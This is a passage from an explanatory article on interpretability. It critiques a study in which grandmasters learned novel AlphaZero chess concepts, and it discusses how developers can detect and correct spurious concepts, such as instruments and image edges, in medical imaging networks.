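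The last filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in AlphaZero's activations, once using its own games and once using human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both filters.

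The novelty filter compares games, so an idea can pass as new even if grandmasters know it, since they may seldom play it because it is risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues also point to the greater variety in AlphaZero's games. In one layer, activations from those games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for human games. More variety is consistent with new concepts, but it doesn't show that any of the extra directions contain useful ones.

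### What the grandmasters learned

The four players had all held world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

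| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 25 per cent of the puzzles before their lessons and 47 per cent afterwards. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to the same square. The weakness later made it possible to sacrifice the queen for two less valuable pieces. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Players described AlphaZero's ideas as new and not natural.

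Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which they call statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.32. The average gain would still be more than two and a half times that minimum. But a simple sign test, which counts only the number of gains and losses, gives a p-value of 0.11.

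A bigger problem is the lack of a control group. The researchers compared lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions when they taught the student program, but not when they taught the grandmasters, who may have learned only that the answer tends to be a surprising move. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, though they think top players are less prone to it because they always look for such moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier by chance. A stronger study would teach each player half of the concepts, show them random AlphaZero positions of similar difficulty in place of the other half, and test them on all the concepts.

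The study makes it plausible that experts can learn from a machine's examples without a name or definition, but it doesn't establish that they learned the specific concepts the algorithm found. Even the researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, though they gave a rough idea of its meaning by relating it to known concepts such as control of space. A doctor could study scans grouped by an unfamiliar concept in the same way, but she would have to check what she learned against patients' outcomes, because agreeing with the network wouldn't prove her right.

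### Correcting the network

Experts' judgements help patients only if someone acts on them. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) makes this point in its account of the dermatology audit, saying that the audit would give developers a chance to correct the problems it finds.

Storås and colleagues had tried to correct their network before they consulted the gastroenterologists. In early experiments, it reacted to black corners and bright reflections, so they cropped the images to remove the black edges, evened out the contrast and trained the network on the result. But CRP later showed that a concept representing black edges and text was still highly relevant to the "abnormal" class. Developers should therefore test for the spurious concept again after a correction.

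They don't report retraining the network to ignore instruments. One way to do this would be to paste tubes into normal and abnormal training images equally often, so that a tube no longer predicts the answer. The pasting test comes from *Reveal to Revise*, a 2023 paper by Pahde and others, which treats correcting such biases as a repeated cycle.

Lang and colleagues suggest changing the data or the training method. For chest X-rays, developers could train separate networks for portable and standard images. For eye photographs, clinics could ask patients to remove make-up, but this would help only if future patients were willing to do the same. Removing eyeliner also won't stop the network from using sex to predict low haemoglobin if it can infer sex from other features of the eye. Doctors have to decide whether using sex in this way is acceptable before developers can know what to correct.

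Another option is to leave the images unchanged and remove the concept direction from every activation, using the ablation formula from earlier. This is quick, but it depends on having the right direction. Suppose polyps change activations along (1, 0), while the estimated direction for instruments is (0.6, 0.8). An image with a polyp and no instrument has the activation (5, 0), whose projection on the instrument direction is 3. Removing this projection leaves (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which reduces the polyp signal by more than a third.

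Comparing overall accuracy before and after a correction can be misleading. If instruments really are more common in normal images at one hospital, a network that ignores them may do slightly worse on that hospital's test set, even though it is safer elsewhere. Suppose a correction to the gastroenterology network raised the share of abnormal images it recognized from 78.3 to 90 per cent when an instrument was present, but lowered it from 94.3 to 93 per cent when there was none. The gain of 11.7 percentage points would outweigh the loss of 1.3, and the network would detect more disease overall, wherever instruments appear in more than 10 per cent of abnormal images. Developers should report accuracy for each class, separately for images with and without the spurious concept, so that a hospital can make this calculation for its own patients.
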